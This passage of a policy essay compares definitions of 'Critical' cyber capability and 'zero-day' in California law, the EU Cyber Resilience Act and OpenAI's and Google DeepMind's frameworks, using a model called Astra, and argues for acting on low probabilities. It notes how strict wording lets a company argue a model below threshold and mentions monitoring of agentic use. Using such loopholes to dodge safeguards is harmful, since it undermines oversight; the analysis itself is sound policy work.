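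Oddly, under the California wording, if a criminal closely directs a model through an attack that does two billion dollars of damage, the attack also falls outside the cyber part of the definition, because a person supervised it. One can defend this by arguing that criminal law already deals with people who direct attacks. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the law nevertheless covers attacks with or without close supervision, because its category for cyber offence includes models that make large attacks easier for malicious people.

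The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities. A flaw qualifies if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so the maker does not have to establish who knew of the flaw first. Of the three Windows flaws that some outlets called zero-days in January 2026, only the one that attackers had used before the patch clearly fits this definition.

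Laboratory results, such as the Illinois experiments and OpenAI's tests of Astra, do not count under the Act. Most of Anthropic's "thousands of zero-days" would not count either, since nobody is known to have used them in an attack. This standard suits a law about reporting attacks, but it would be a poor threshold for AI developers, who need to act before anyone uses their model in one.

### Can loose wording bring earlier precautions?

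Loose terms have an advantage in a safety rule, because a company that waits for undeniable proof may wait too long. If "zero-day" includes recently published flaws, for example, a model reaches the threshold earlier, and the company has to strengthen its safeguards earlier.

OpenAI took early precautions without changing its definition of Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all uses in which Astra acted as an agent. Twenty-five days later, it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

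A simple calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that the model is Critical, *c* the cost of the precautions, and *L* the expected loss they would prevent if it is. The precautions are worth their cost when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *L*.

If they cost $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss (both figures are invented), a probability above 2 percent is enough to justify them. The company can be very unsure about *p*, but it needs to know which event *p* refers to. If "zero-day" can also mean a published flaw, *p* may rise sharply even though the model is no more dangerous. People may stop paying attention after several such alarms, which is Fortra's objection to the wider use of "zero-day".

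Google DeepMind (2025) also separates the definition of a level from when precautions begin. In an update to its safety framework, the company writes that it has sharpened the definitions of its critical capability levels and continues to apply safeguards before a model reaches them.

But strict wording can create loopholes. A company that wanted to keep Astra below the Critical level could have argued that the experts' second request in the browser test, and the source code they supplied, counted as human intervention. Neither point would reassure a potential victim, because an attacker can also type a second request and download the source code of many important programs. A better rule would count help as human intervention only if it requires expertise, which is close to what OpenAI told its experts during the tests.

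Precise thresholds also achieve little if the required response is vague. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls OpenAI's standard for safeguards at the High level "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance is enough. Safeguards at the Critical level must also "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

In one post, OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating and said it was confident in the safeguards. Over the preceding weeks, while the rating was still uncertain, the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before the post and released Astra two days after it. Once the rating was official, OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.
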